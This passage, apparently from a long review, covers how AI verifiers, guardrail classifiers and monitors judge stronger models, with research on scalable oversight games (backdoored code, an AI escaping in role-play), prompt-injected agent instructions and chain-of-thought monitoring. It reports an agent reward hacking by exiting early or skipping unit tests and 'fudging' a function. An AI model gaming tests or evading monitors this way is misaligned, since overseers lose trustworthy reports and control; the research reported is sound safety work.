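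On hard problems, the verifier's skill made little difference. In mathematics, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65% on problems that scored 0.1 to 0.3, and in the other two subjects it hardly changed with the verifier's skill. Zhou and colleagues suggest that even the best verifiers in the experiment were not good enough at these problems to check answers reliably. If so, a much more capable verifier could still do better.

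Models that could solve a problem were not always good at judging solutions to it. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, but their balanced accuracy as judges differed by about 10 percentage points. The difference may come from how well each model detects subtle mistakes in reasoning it did not produce.

The advantage of using a better verifier also shrank as the generator improved. With stronger generators, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B differed less in how much they improved the accepted answers. On the reasoning problems, both missed more than half of the strongest generator's mistakes, and GPT-4o missed more than Qwen2.5-7B did. GPT-4o still had slightly higher balanced accuracy because it rejected fewer correct answers.

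### Rejecting answers that are right

Difficulty affected false alarms much more than misses. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors that draws on the same experiment, reports a false alarm rate of 49.0% on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest.

Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, which leads to false alarms when their own answer is wrong. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball to Alice's. The probability that the bags end up with the same contents is 1/3, because Bob must pick one of the two matching balls among the six in his bag. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the smallest models in the experiment, got this right, but GPT-4o arrived at 1/5 and rejected the correct solution.

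An automated analysis of GPT-4o's verdicts found a mistake of this kind in 39.1% of its false alarms on hard problems. The rest must have had other causes or contained mistakes that the analysis did not detect.

A verifier that compares the generator's answer with its own can do worse than a coin toss. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always chooses a wrong one. It then rejects every correct answer, so its false alarm rate is 100%. If the generator also picks a wrong option, there is a 50% chance that it picks the same one and the verifier accepts it, so the miss rate is 50%. Balanced accuracy is then 25%. Verifiers' balanced accuracy did fall below 50% on the hardest reasoning problems, some of which had only three options.

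### Judging a question one cannot answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether a judge needs to know the answer. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions on business and finance, each with a reference answer. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 responses correct, incorrect or unsure. The researchers left out the 14% of responses on which the markers reached no clear verdict.

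Five of the models then served as judges. The researchers measured the judges' agreement with the human markers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Without a correct reference answer, the judges agreed closely with the markers only on questions they had answered correctly themselves. When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference and chose between two responses, kappa fell from 0.86 to 0.16 on questions it could not answer.

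This comparison alone cannot show that not knowing the answer makes a model judge badly, because the questions a model gets wrong are also harder in other ways. The reference answers provide better evidence, since a correct reference written by a person restored much of the lost agreement on the same questions. With such references, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better than GPT-4o did without them.

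Kappa depended heavily on the quality of the reference. On questions that GPT-4o answered correctly, it was 0.46 without a reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answer and 0.69 with a person's answer. It fell to 0.21 with references that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. References can also be wrong by accident, as were 15 of the 40 that GPT-4 wrote for the MT-Bench questions, which had a wrong final answer or invalid reasoning.

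These results are compatible with the finding that difficulty had no clear effect on most verifiers' miss rates. Kappa falls when a judge rejects correct answers as well as when it accepts wrong ones, and these false alarms rose sharply on hard problems. A judge that cannot answer a question may therefore err mainly by rejecting correct answers, while its miss rate depends more on how convincing the wrong ones are.

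### Faults that a model cannot repair

In a more recent experiment, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted faults in answers by OpenAI's o3 model to 500 demanding questions, including mathematics and programming problems. Gemini 3 Flash, a fast Google model, made four flawed versions of each answer. It reversed a cause and its effect, removed a crucial detail, swapped one name or number for another, or inverted a logical condition. For example, a database command meant to delete inactive users might lose the words that restrict it to them, and so delete every user.

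Models then tried to repair the flawed answers, once with feedback that explained the fault and once without. The researchers selected cases in which the small model Qwen3-8B had fixed the fault only with feedback, so that each pair of repairs had a known right choice. Gemini 3 Flash judged each pair. It chose the fixed answer 87.7% of the time when it had itself repaired the same fault without feedback, but only 72.2% of the time when it had needed the feedback.

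Judging and repairing are therefore related but distinct skills. Gemini 3 Flash still recognised most of the repairs it could not have made without feedback. As with the finance questions, some faults may be harder than others for both tasks.

Using a stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, helped with a small model's failures but not with those of a model closer to its own level. On pairs that Qwen3-8B had produced, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the fixed answer 80.8% of the time, compared with 67.6% when Qwen3-8B judged its own repairs. On pairs from cases that Gemini 3 Flash could not repair without feedback, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the fixed answer 54.6% of the time, almost the same as the 54.4% for Gemini 3 Flash itself.

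Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the original answer to the one with a planted fault in at least 96.6% of comparisons for every type of fault, so the 54.6% does not mean that it could not recognise the faults. Those pairs were nearly identical except for the fault, whereas two attempted repairs may differ in many other ways. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that repairs made without feedback changed the style more often and the content less often, and that the judge tended to favour stylistic changes.

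Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged which repairs had succeeded, although for that task its prompt described how to fix the fault. Human annotators agreed well with these judgments on a sample of the planted faults (kappa 0.81). Agreement was only 0.24 on faults that users had pointed out in real conversations, so the results from planted faults are more trustworthy.

Newer models provide less evidence on how widening the gap affects error detection. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 12.5% of a set of visual puzzles, to judge answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 62.5%. Judges in the study became more likely to agree with a stronger model after it argued for its answer, whether or not the answer was right. But each judge saw answers from only one generator, so the study does not show how a judge's miss rate would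 change with a stronger generator. Judges also differed in how readily they accepted answers, and Claude Opus 4.5 tended to reject answers when it saw no arguments for them.

### Oversight as a game between unequal players

In most of these experiments the generators were trying to give correct answers. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied models that were trying to deceive. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent, and borrowed the Elo rating system from chess:

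probability that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning. That chance falls to 9.1% (1/11) if the overseer is rated 400 points lower and rises to 90.9% if it is rated 400 points higher.

Every model received two ratings for each game, one as overseer and one as opponent, based on its results against the other models. The researchers measured general capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

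They proposed that a model's rating in a game depends on its general rating *g* in three stages:

- Below some level *g*₁, the model cannot play properly, and its game rating stays at a low plateau.
- Between *g*₁ and *g*₂, its game rating rises in a straight line. If the slope is α, each extra point of general rating adds α points to the game rating.
- Above *g*₂, the model already plays as well as the game allows, and its rating stays at a high plateau.

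Noughts and crosses has a low ceiling of this kind, because two perfect players always draw however intelligent they are. Similarly, in the earlier factoring example, a judge that multiplies correctly has already reached the high plateau, so a more capable generator gains no advantage over it. To test the curve, the researchers had models write programs for a simple counting game with a known winning strategy, and the ratings roughly followed the three stages.

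They then studied four games that resemble parts of oversight. The last column of the table shows the estimated chance of success when the most capable opponent's general rating is 400 points above the first overseer's.

| Game | The overseer's task | Which role gains more from capability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after hearing two debaters | Overseer | 51.7% |
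| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | Overseer | 9.4% |

The overseer's 51.7% success rate in Debate is barely better than chance, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Success rates in the other three games are much lower, but random play almost never wins those games.

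These success rates are also extrapolations. The 14 models had general ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points, so no pair was 400 points apart. To extend the curves, the researchers assumed that the ratings would keep following the fitted lines and not plateau. Chatbot Arena ratings are an imperfect measure of capability because they partly reflect which style of answer people like.

The overseer's win rate in the game Backdoor Code doesn't measure detection alone, because the overseer also wins if the opponent fails to produce a working backdoor. More capable opponents won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Among working backdoors, those of more capable models were no harder to detect.

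This differs from the pattern in wrong mathematics solutions, where stronger generators' mistakes were harder to catch. The backdoors only had to pass automated tests and were often obvious to people, so this result does not refute that pattern. But it suggests that greater general capability may not make every kind of fault subtler, at least over the range tested.

### Splitting a gap into steps

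Some researchers hope to cross a large capability gap in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees a still stronger one, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. The percentages in the table above are already based on the number of steps that gives the best result.

Suppose that each extra point of general rating adds one point to both the overseer's and the opponent's game ratings. Let *G* be the total gap in general rating, *n* the number of equal steps, and *a* the overseer's advantage in game rating over an opponent of equal general capability. The opponent is then ahead by *G*/*n* − *a* points at each step. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance is

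[1 / (1 + 10^((*G*/*n* − *a*)/400))]^*n*

If the two roles have identical curves, *a* is 0. A single step across a 400-point gap then succeeds 9.1% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds about 24% of the time, and both succeed 5.8% of the time. Smaller steps make each game easier, but not by enough to offset the extra game. Even an overseer that faces an equally capable opponent loses half the time, so the chance of success keeps falling as steps are added.

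Splitting the gap can help if the game favours the overseer. The table compares identical curves with a 400-point advantage for the overseer.

| Number of steps across a 400-point gap | Identical curves | Overseer has a 400-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% |

Two steps are best in the last column, and more steps lower the chance again. Engels and colleagues show that as the overseer's advantage grows very large, the best number of steps for a gap of *G* points approaches *G* × ln(10)/400. This is about 2.3 for a 400-point gap and 8.6 for a 1,500-point gap, so a developer would have to choose a nearby whole number.

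The calculation multiplies the chances of success at each step, which assumes the steps are independent, but real steps may be linked. If the first overseer misses a fault in the second model, that model may be unable to notice the same fault in the third, or unwilling to report it. Under the formula, the whole process has failed once the first overseer misses the fault, but the developers might not know this and might go on trusting each new overseer.

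## How guardrail classifiers age as models improve

A guardrail classifier learns from a fixed set of examples, then judges the outputs of models that may not have existed when its developers collected those examples. Its judgments can therefore become less accurate even though the classifier stays the same. How quickly this happens depends on how the developers built it.

### From a written policy to a verdict

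Developers start with a written policy on what to allow and block. The policy behind *HaloGuard 1.0* has 29 sections on harmful topics and 17 on harmless ones, with 2,940 subcategories in total.

The next step is to gather labeled examples, either by having people collect and annotate conversations or by having a language model write examples to fit the policy. HaloGuard's developers used about 1.26 million examples, most of them machine-made. They gave every harmful subcategory a harmless counterpart on the same topic, with similar vocabulary but a different intent. For example, a request to write a fraudulent email might be paired with a request to explain such emails to new staff, and a classifier that relies on keywords will get one of them wrong.

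Training on harmless examples also helps a classifier catch harm. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that synthetic harmless examples improved its classifiers' robustness by over 40%. The paper suggests that these examples taught the classifiers to recognise harmless requests more clearly, which matters because developers use such requests to set the threshold for flagging.

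Machine-made examples tend to be cleaner and more uniform than what real users type, so a classifier can score well on similar test examples and do worse on real traffic. HaloGuard's developers tried to reduce this gap by imitating the style of real conversations.

Developers then fine-tune a small language model on the examples. Most such classifiers write out their verdict as text, but Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, describe one with 0.3 billion parameters that produces only scores. It reads the text together with a list of possible labels and gives each label a number. For the labels "safe" and "unsafe", with scores *a* and *b*, the probability of "unsafe" is

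*p* = e^*b* / (e^*a* + e^*b*)

If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 1.2, *p* is about 0.73. GLiGuard picks the more probable label, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. It also scores 14 categories of harm and flags the text if any of them reaches 0.5. This second rule raised its score by 4.3 points on a test of plainly harmful prompts and lowered it by 4.0 points on OpenAI's moderation test, where it caused more false alarms.

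The last part is the action that follows a flag, such as refusing or passing the case to another judge. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a cascade with two thresholds, in which a probe decides the clear cases and a language model decides those in between. According to *Exstill*, the probe passes about 8% of traffic to the language model, and the combination outperforms the language model alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the system either refuses a flagged prompt or has the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answer it, as *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports.

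### Small classifiers on standard tests

Most comparisons of guardrail classifiers use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of harmful items that the classifier catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 depends heavily on the share of harmful outputs in the test. In the example from the first section, where 1% of outputs were harmful, the judge had a recall of 90% and a precision of 31%, so its F1 was 46%. If half the outputs had been harmful, the same judge would have scored 94%. Standard tests contain a far larger share of harmful outputs than real traffic, so a high F1 on them does not mean most flags in deployment will be right.

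The table shows Zaratiana and colleagues' results, averaged over five tests of prompts and four of responses. The descriptions of the six larger classifiers' training data come from *HaloGuard 1.0*.

| Classifier | Parameters (billions) | Training examples | F1 on prompts | F1 on responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | 0.3 | WildGuard's, with added machine-made labels | 87.7 | 82.7 |
| WildGuard | 7 | Collected and annotated | 88.0 | 82.4 |
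| PolyGuard | 7 | Collected and machine-translated | 89.4 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 | Collected and synthetic | 88.7 | 84.1 |
| NemoGuard | 8 | Collected and synthetic | 84.6 | 75.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | Collected and annotated | 82.5 | 70.8 |
| ShieldGemma | 27 | Synthetic | 69.6 | 66.5 |

On responses, GLiGuard scored within 1.4 points of the best classifier, Qwen3Guard, which is more than 20 times its size. The largest model had the lowest average on both prompts and responses. GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds to classify a short text, compared with 426 for Qwen3Guard.

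These classifiers differ in training as well as size, but comparisons within one family give a similar result. In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained versions of one design with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, which had average scores of 82.9, 84.3 and 84.9. In the same tests, Qwen3Guard's score rose only from 83.0 with 0.6 billion parameters to 84.5 with 8 billion. The policy mattered more than size. Qwen3Guard can label a text "controversial", and the largest version's F1 on requests shifted between 76.5 and 83.7 depending on whether that label counted as safe or unsafe.

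However, the averages hide large differences between tests. GLiGuard beat Qwen3Guard by 14 points on one set of responses (84.5 against 70.5) but lost by 18 on another, XSTest (74.3 against 92.1). XSTest contains harmless requests that look harmful, and Zaratiana and colleagues acknowledge that harmless trigger words can mislead GLiGuard. The small model therefore did worst on the test designed to make surface cues unreliable. Size can't be the whole reason, because PolyGuard, which has 7 billion parameters, scored only 63.4 on XSTest.

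Wrong labels in the tests may also make good classifiers look more alike than they are, because a better classifier gets no credit for correct answers on mislabeled items. HaloGuard's 0.8-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions averaged 90.9 and 92.0 on seven sets of prompts. After reviewing the apparent misses, its developers attributed most of them to wrong labels.

### Judging a model's reasoning

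A reasoning model's chain of thought can contain harmful instructions even when its final answer is a refusal. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guardrail classifiers on such material. They gave 1,993 English and Chinese prompts to four small reasoning models, two of which had been edited to stop them refusing, and kept 5,000 complete sets of prompt, chain of thought and answer.

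The classifiers averaged an F1 of 75.8 on the prompts, 70.5 on the answers and 66.3 on the chains of thought. Much of this decline could come from the mix of examples, since 57% of the prompts were unsafe but only 46% of the chains of thought were. The F1 of a classifier that flagged everything would fall from about 73 on the prompts to about 63 on the chains of thought.

The mix of safe and unsafe examples does not explain the better classifiers' decline. PolyGuard's 8-billion-parameter version missed 9.6% of unsafe prompts and flagged 9.1% of safe ones. At those error rates, it would have scored about 90 on the chains of thought, but it scored 82.6. The best classifier on the chains of thought, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, missed 13.7% of the unsafe ones and flagged 15.8% of the safe ones.

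Wu and colleagues tested five families in more than one size. The table shows how many F1 points each family's largest version gained over its smallest.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Prompts | Chains of thought | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 and 8 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6 and 8 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 4.5 |
| PolyGuard | 0.5 and 8 | 7.6 | 16.7 | 15.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 and 8 | 24.8 | 10.2 | 14.9 |
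| ShieldGemma | 2 and 9 | 11.1 | 5.1 | 7.5 |

In the three newer families, classifier size made more difference on chains of thought than on prompts. This was clearest in YuFeng-XGuard, whose two versions were equally good on prompts. In the two older families, size made more difference on prompts, mainly because the small versions did so badly on them, with F1 scores below 50. Size therefore seems to matter more on harder material once a small classifier can handle easier material well.

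Newer classifiers were not always better. On chains of thought, the original Llama Guard scored 24.3, Llama Guard 2 scored 63.7, and Llama Guard 4 scored 50.7. Most of these classifiers learned from prompts and final answers, so chains of thought were a new kind of text for them.

*TRACE* has two limits as evidence of how classifiers age. Its four reasoning models were small, so it tests classifiers on a new kind of text but not on the output of more capable models. Its labels come mostly from a majority vote of three large language models, with people stepping in only when those models could not quote evidence for their verdict, so a classifier can be marked correct when it makes the same mistakes as those models.

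### Violations that look like ordinary requests

A classifier can also perform very differently on two kinds of violation. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) tested Llama Guard 3 8B on a curated set of 60 actions by AI agents, and on instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle tasks such as banking and email. Some AgentDojo instructions come from the user, while others are injected, meaning an outsider planted them in material the agent reads.

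Llama Guard flagged 85% of the curated violations but only 54% of the injected instructions. Its false alarm rates were similar, at 9% and 10%, so a stricter threshold does not explain the difference. The samples were small, and with only 35 injected instructions, the true detection rate for them could plausibly lie anywhere between 38% and 70%.

Missing context probably explains part of the gap. The classifier saw each AgentDojo instruction without the surrounding conversation. An injected request to send a payment is a violation because of who wrote it, but its text can read just like a genuine request.

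Ray tested judges of three sizes on 123 pairs of identical actions. In one version of each pair the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from an untrusted source. All three judges could see where the instruction came from. The judge with 0.5 billion parameters gave both versions the same risk score every time. The one with 3 billion gave the unauthorised version a higher score in 15 pairs and tied on the other 108, while the one with 7 billion got 116 pairs right.

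Ray tested 23 judges on the AgentDojo instructions and found that their number of parameters did not predict which were best. This is weak evidence that size has no effect, because 132 instructions are too few to detect moderate differences between judges.

### Judges trained on older models' answers

None of these comparisons isolates the age of the training data. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, did so for judges of correctness. They sampled 20 answers from each of nine models to questions from DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems. The models fell into two distinct groups by the share of answers they got right:

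- The weak group scored 17% to 26%. It contained Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B.
- The strong group scored 42% to 50%. It contained Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Small-24B, Gemma-3-12B and two Qwen-2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

The strong models were generally newer, so they represent models that appear after a developer trains a judge, while the other group represents those available at the time of training.

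Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three models as judges, two with 8 billion parameters and one with 24 billion, and trained each in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning trained the judge on explanations that had led a teacher model to the right verdict. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained it to prefer good explanations over bad ones. The third method combined the two. Each test item paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model, and the judge had to pick the right one.

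Let A(train, test) be the accuracy of a judge trained on one group's answers and tested on another's. The two main measures are

FutureProof = A(weak, strong) − A(weak, weak)

RefreshAdvantage = A(strong, strong) − A(weak, strong)

FutureProof measures how a judge's accuracy changes when it evaluates responses from stronger models than those it trained on. Accuracy fell for all nine combinations of judge model and training method, including those that used the larger judge.

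RefreshAdvantage measures how much retraining on the stronger models' answers helps, and it was positive in every case. Gains were small with supervised fine-tuning and largest with DPO, at 4.3 percentage points for Ministral-8B and 7.6 for the 24-billion-parameter judge, so the larger judge lost more by relying on old data. Singh and colleagues found consistent trends on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields.

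Outdated training data seems to be one cause of a negative FutureProof, separate from any added difficulty in judging stronger models' answers. The rising miss rates in the previous section suggest that those answers are harder to judge. But with one exception among the nine, the retrained judges did better on the strong group's answers than on the weak group's, which should not have happened if the strong answers were much harder in themselves. Judges did best on the kind of answers they had trained on.

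Judges trained on the strong group's answers with supervised fine-tuning were slightly worse at assessing the weak group's answers than judges trained on the weak group's answers. With DPO, some were better. A developer can therefore replace an old judge with one trained on newer models' answers without losing much ability to assess older models.

Developers can also update an existing judge instead of training a new one. Singh and colleagues took the judges trained on weak answers with DPO and trained them further on strong ones. All three then handled the shift to stronger models better, and two did almost as well as judges trained from scratch on strong answers. On the weak answers, two of the updated judges beat their counterparts trained only on strong answers, while the third did worse.

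Nearly all the judges were also less accurate on unfamiliar questions than on new answers to questions from their training data, and the largest judge's accuracy dropped the most. Some of what the judges had learned was evidently about particular problems rather than how to spot a mistake.

### Does the same happen to safety classifiers?

Singh and colleagues studied judges of correctness, so applying their result to safety classifiers is an inference. That inference is most plausible for classifiers that read responses, because a new generator changes the text they see. Classifiers that read only prompts judge text written mostly by people, which a more capable generator doesn't directly change. Users may still ask for different things once a model can do more.

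Harmful outputs may also be easier to recognise than incorrect ones. A dangerous instruction from a new model could resemble one from an old model closely enough for an old classifier to catch it, but a wrong proof from a model that is better at mathematics may contain none of the kinds of mistake that a judge has learned to notice.

Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) come closer to a direct test in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*. They combined nine safety datasets into one set of 32,460 conversations and relabelled it under a single policy. Three language models from different companies agreed on 20,133 labels, and people decided the other 12,327. Mo and colleagues then fine-tuned existing classifiers on seven of the datasets and kept the other two for testing.

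Fine-tuning removed most of the larger Qwen3Guard model's advantage on new conversations from the seven familiar datasets. Before fine-tuning, the model with 0.6 billion parameters scored an F1 of 68.8 and the one with 8 billion scored 80.2. Afterward, they scored 89.8 and 91.3.

On the two unfamiliar datasets, all four classifiers that Mo and colleagues report did much worse.

| Fine-tuned classifier | F1, familiar sources | F1, unfamiliar sources | Accuracy, unfamiliar sources |
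|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 90.5 | 66.1 | 84.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 90.9 | 65.6 | 83.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 91.4 | 46.4 | 83.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.3 | 36.9 | 81.5% |

F1 fell partly because harmful conversations were rarer in the unfamiliar datasets, but the classifiers also missed many of them. The F1 and accuracy figures together imply that ShieldGemma correctly flagged about 15.4% of the conversations in the unfamiliar test set as harmful, so at least that share was harmful. Qwen3Guard 8B correctly flagged only about 5.4%, so it missed at least 65% of the harmful conversations, even though 81.5% of its verdicts were right.

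These four classifiers scored within a point of each other on familiar sources, so a developer who tested them only on those sources would have had no warning of failures on unfamiliar material. The experiment varied the source of the conversations but not the generator's capability, so it shows that safety classifiers can fail on unfamiliar material, but not that better generators cause these failures. Researchers could test that directly by repeating Singh and colleagues' design with harmful and harmless responses from older and newer models.

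Mo and colleagues also studied how to extend classifiers to new kinds of threat. Fine-tuning a single classifier on each new threat in turn can damage its performance on earlier ones. They instead used a separate small classifier for each of five areas, such as cybersecurity or agent safety, and a router that selects which of them to run on a conversation. To cover a new area, developers train one more classifier and update the router, leaving the existing classifiers unchanged. This preserved performance across threat categories better than repeatedly fine-tuning one classifier, but the largest version's F1 on the unfamiliar datasets was still only 66.3.

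### Keeping a deployed classifier current

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers show how a developer revises such a system. The company generates their training examples from a written policy it calls a constitution. The first version raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues lowered false alarms by identifying harmless topics that a classifier refused too often, adding them to the constitution and retraining.

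The next version judged each reply together with its prompt, which Anthropic says increased computation by 50%. The company offset the increase with the cascade described in the first section. Cunningham and colleagues report that the final system needs about a fortieth of the computation of a single classifier reading every exchange. In traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of harmless queries, a rate 87% lower than the first version's.

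The final system's first stage is the linear probe described earlier. When Cunningham and colleagues set several classifiers to the same refusal rate, the best probe resisted attacks almost as well as a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 and better than a smaller external classifier. The probe also shared fewer mistakes with the external classifiers than they shared with each other, so combining the two kinds caught more than either did alone.

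Probes and external classifiers age differently. A developer can keep using an external classifier with a new generator, and may not notice that it has become outdated. A probe depends on the internal activations of one model, so the developer has to train a new probe for each generator. This takes work, but it prevents the developer from carrying over an old probe by default.

In June 2026, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that users of Claude Fable 5 might see more false alarms while the company adjusted its classifiers to new threats. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that reduced switches to a weaker model after biology questions by about 85% in the company's tests. That figure doesn't measure the miss rate, which may rise when a classifier flags less.

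Anthropic has also added a check that changes with the generator. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes how Claude receives a short instruction after each response to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm is involved and how urgently a person should review it. This adds little computation because the model has already processed the conversation. Because the same model generates and judges the response, releasing a better model doesn't create a capability gap between generator and judge.

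On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of those it labeled high priority, with a false alarm rate of 1%. That rate is 20 times the constitutional classifiers' refusal rate on harmless queries, but a false alarm here only adds a conversation that people may review. Zhang and colleagues say the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other checks had missed. The 78% and 94% figures measure agreement with another AI judge, though, so they exclude harmful conversations that both missed.

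## How monitors judge agents more capable than themselves

A guardrail classifier usually judges a single exchange, but a monitor may have to follow an agent through hundreds of steps. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., March 2025) reported that a fairly weak model could monitor a much stronger one in this way. OpenAI was training its most advanced reasoning model on programming tasks and rewarding it when its code passed all the unit tests. The model learned two ways to cheat that worked in nearly every task. It could exit the program before all the tests had run, or raise an error that made the testing software skip them.

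The monitor was GPT-4o, which is much weaker at programming than the agent. One version saw only the agent's actions (its commands, code edits and final output), while the other also read its chain of thought. The table shows each version's miss rate.

| Type of cheating | Actions only | Actions and chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Exiting early | 60% | 7% |
| Skipping tests | 20% | 3% |
| Overall | 40% | 5% |

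About 81% of the first version's flags and 77% of the second's concerned one of these two cheats. The share of correct flags was probably higher, because the prompt asked GPT-4o to look for any kind of cheating.

### Why the weaker model succeeded

In one run, the agent wrote that the tests checked only a certain function, that a genuine solution would be hard, and that it could "fudge" the function so that it always returned true. A monitor that reads this only has to understand the agent's stated plan. That takes much less skill than finding the fault in the code, and it doesn't require knowing how to write a genuine solution.

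Baker and colleagues also explain why agents write down their plans to cheat. Language models learn from human text, where an action usually fits the plan that comes before it. Once an agent has written that it will try to skip some tests, it is more likely to skip them than to write a real fix. Training then reinforces any reasoning that led to a high reward, including reasoning that led to successful cheating.

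The 5% miss rate applies only to the two known cheats. Both were simple enough to find afterwards with a text search, whose results served as the ground truth. The monitor also caught rarer cheats, such as extracting the reference solution from leftover files or replacing a software library's checking functions. The researchers knew of few cheats that the monitor had missed, but they had not searched for them systematically.

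### What a monitor reads and what follows a flag

Some monitors read only the chain of thought. In a second experiment, Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o this way to monitor a less advanced agent that could cheat by editing the tests. The monitor stayed the same throughout, but its miss rate fell almost to zero as the agent trained, because the agent became more open about cheating.

The simplest monitors return a yes or no. Others also name the type of misbehaviour, rate its severity and quote the evidence, which makes a flag easier for a person to check.

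How developers can respond to a flag depends on when the monitor reads the agent's work. If it reads each action before the agent takes it, it can block harmful ones, but it has to decide without seeing the results. Reading the whole run afterwards gives it more evidence, but the harm may already have happened. During training, developers can use flags to find and fix the bugs that an agent exploits. OpenAI did this with both cheats, and its monitor flagged the skipped tests before the staff noticed them.

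### Measuring how well a monitor can follow an agent

Baker and colleagues had studied cheating on programming tasks only. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which summarises the company's paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, covers 13 evaluations in 24 environments. They are of three types:

- Intervention tests change something about the task, for instance by adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change affected the agent's behaviour.
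- Process tests use problems with only a few valid solutions, which experts have listed, and ask the monitor which steps the agent took.
- Outcome tests use a property that researchers can check independently, such as whether the agent cheated, and ask the monitor to predict it.

OpenAI scored the monitors with a measure called g-mean². As *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains, it multiplies the share of positive cases that the monitor catches by the share of negative cases that it correctly leaves alone. For misbehaviour, this is

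g-mean² = (1 − miss rate) × (1 − false alarm rate)

The score multiplies the share of misbehaviour a monitor catches by the share of harmless behaviour it leaves unflagged. A monitor that flags by coin toss scores 0.25 and one that flags everything scores 0, although both have a balanced accuracy of 50%. For a given balanced accuracy, the score is higher when the two error rates are similar. A monitor whose error rates are both 25% scores 0.56, while one that misses half the misbehaviour and never raises a false alarm scores 0.50. Both have a balanced accuracy of 75%.

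In almost every setting, monitors did much better with the chain of thought than with actions and outputs alone. Agents that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI also trained models of different sizes and found that a small model reasoning at length could nearly match a larger one reasoning briefly, while being easier to monitor. A larger model does more computing for each word it writes, so more of its reasoning can stay out of the text. Using the smaller model takes more computation overall, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The researchers trained each size only once, and one model did not fit the trend.

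OpenAI had various monitors judge GPT-5 Thinking, and the more capable ones generally did better. Reasoning models also became better monitors when they had more time to think, so a developer can partly make up for a weak monitor by running it for longer. In a test with o4-mini as the agent, extra time helped more when the monitor could read the chain of thought than when it saw only actions and answers, which makes sense because thinking longer doesn't give a monitor evidence it hasn't seen.

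*Monitorability as a Free Gift* treats monitorability as a property of the agent, independent of the monitor's capability. OpenAI's results fit better with its own view that monitorability depends on both the agent and the monitor. All the monitors and most of the agents were OpenAI models, so the monitors may have shared blind spots with the agents that a monitor from another company would not have.

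Monitors did very badly on Scruples, a test of whether a monitor can detect sycophancy from an agent's reasoning. This is probably because an agent can agree with a user, or tell a simple lie, without planning it first, whereas cheating on a programming task usually takes some planning, which leaves a trace in the chain of thought.

Asking the agent about its behaviour afterwards can give a monitor more evidence. OpenAI asked the agent follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and gave the monitor the agent's new chain of thought. This improved detection, especially when the agent had originally reasoned only briefly. Detection improved less when the monitor saw only the agent's answers, so the agents revealed more in their reasoning than they told the user.

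### A newer agent that reveals less

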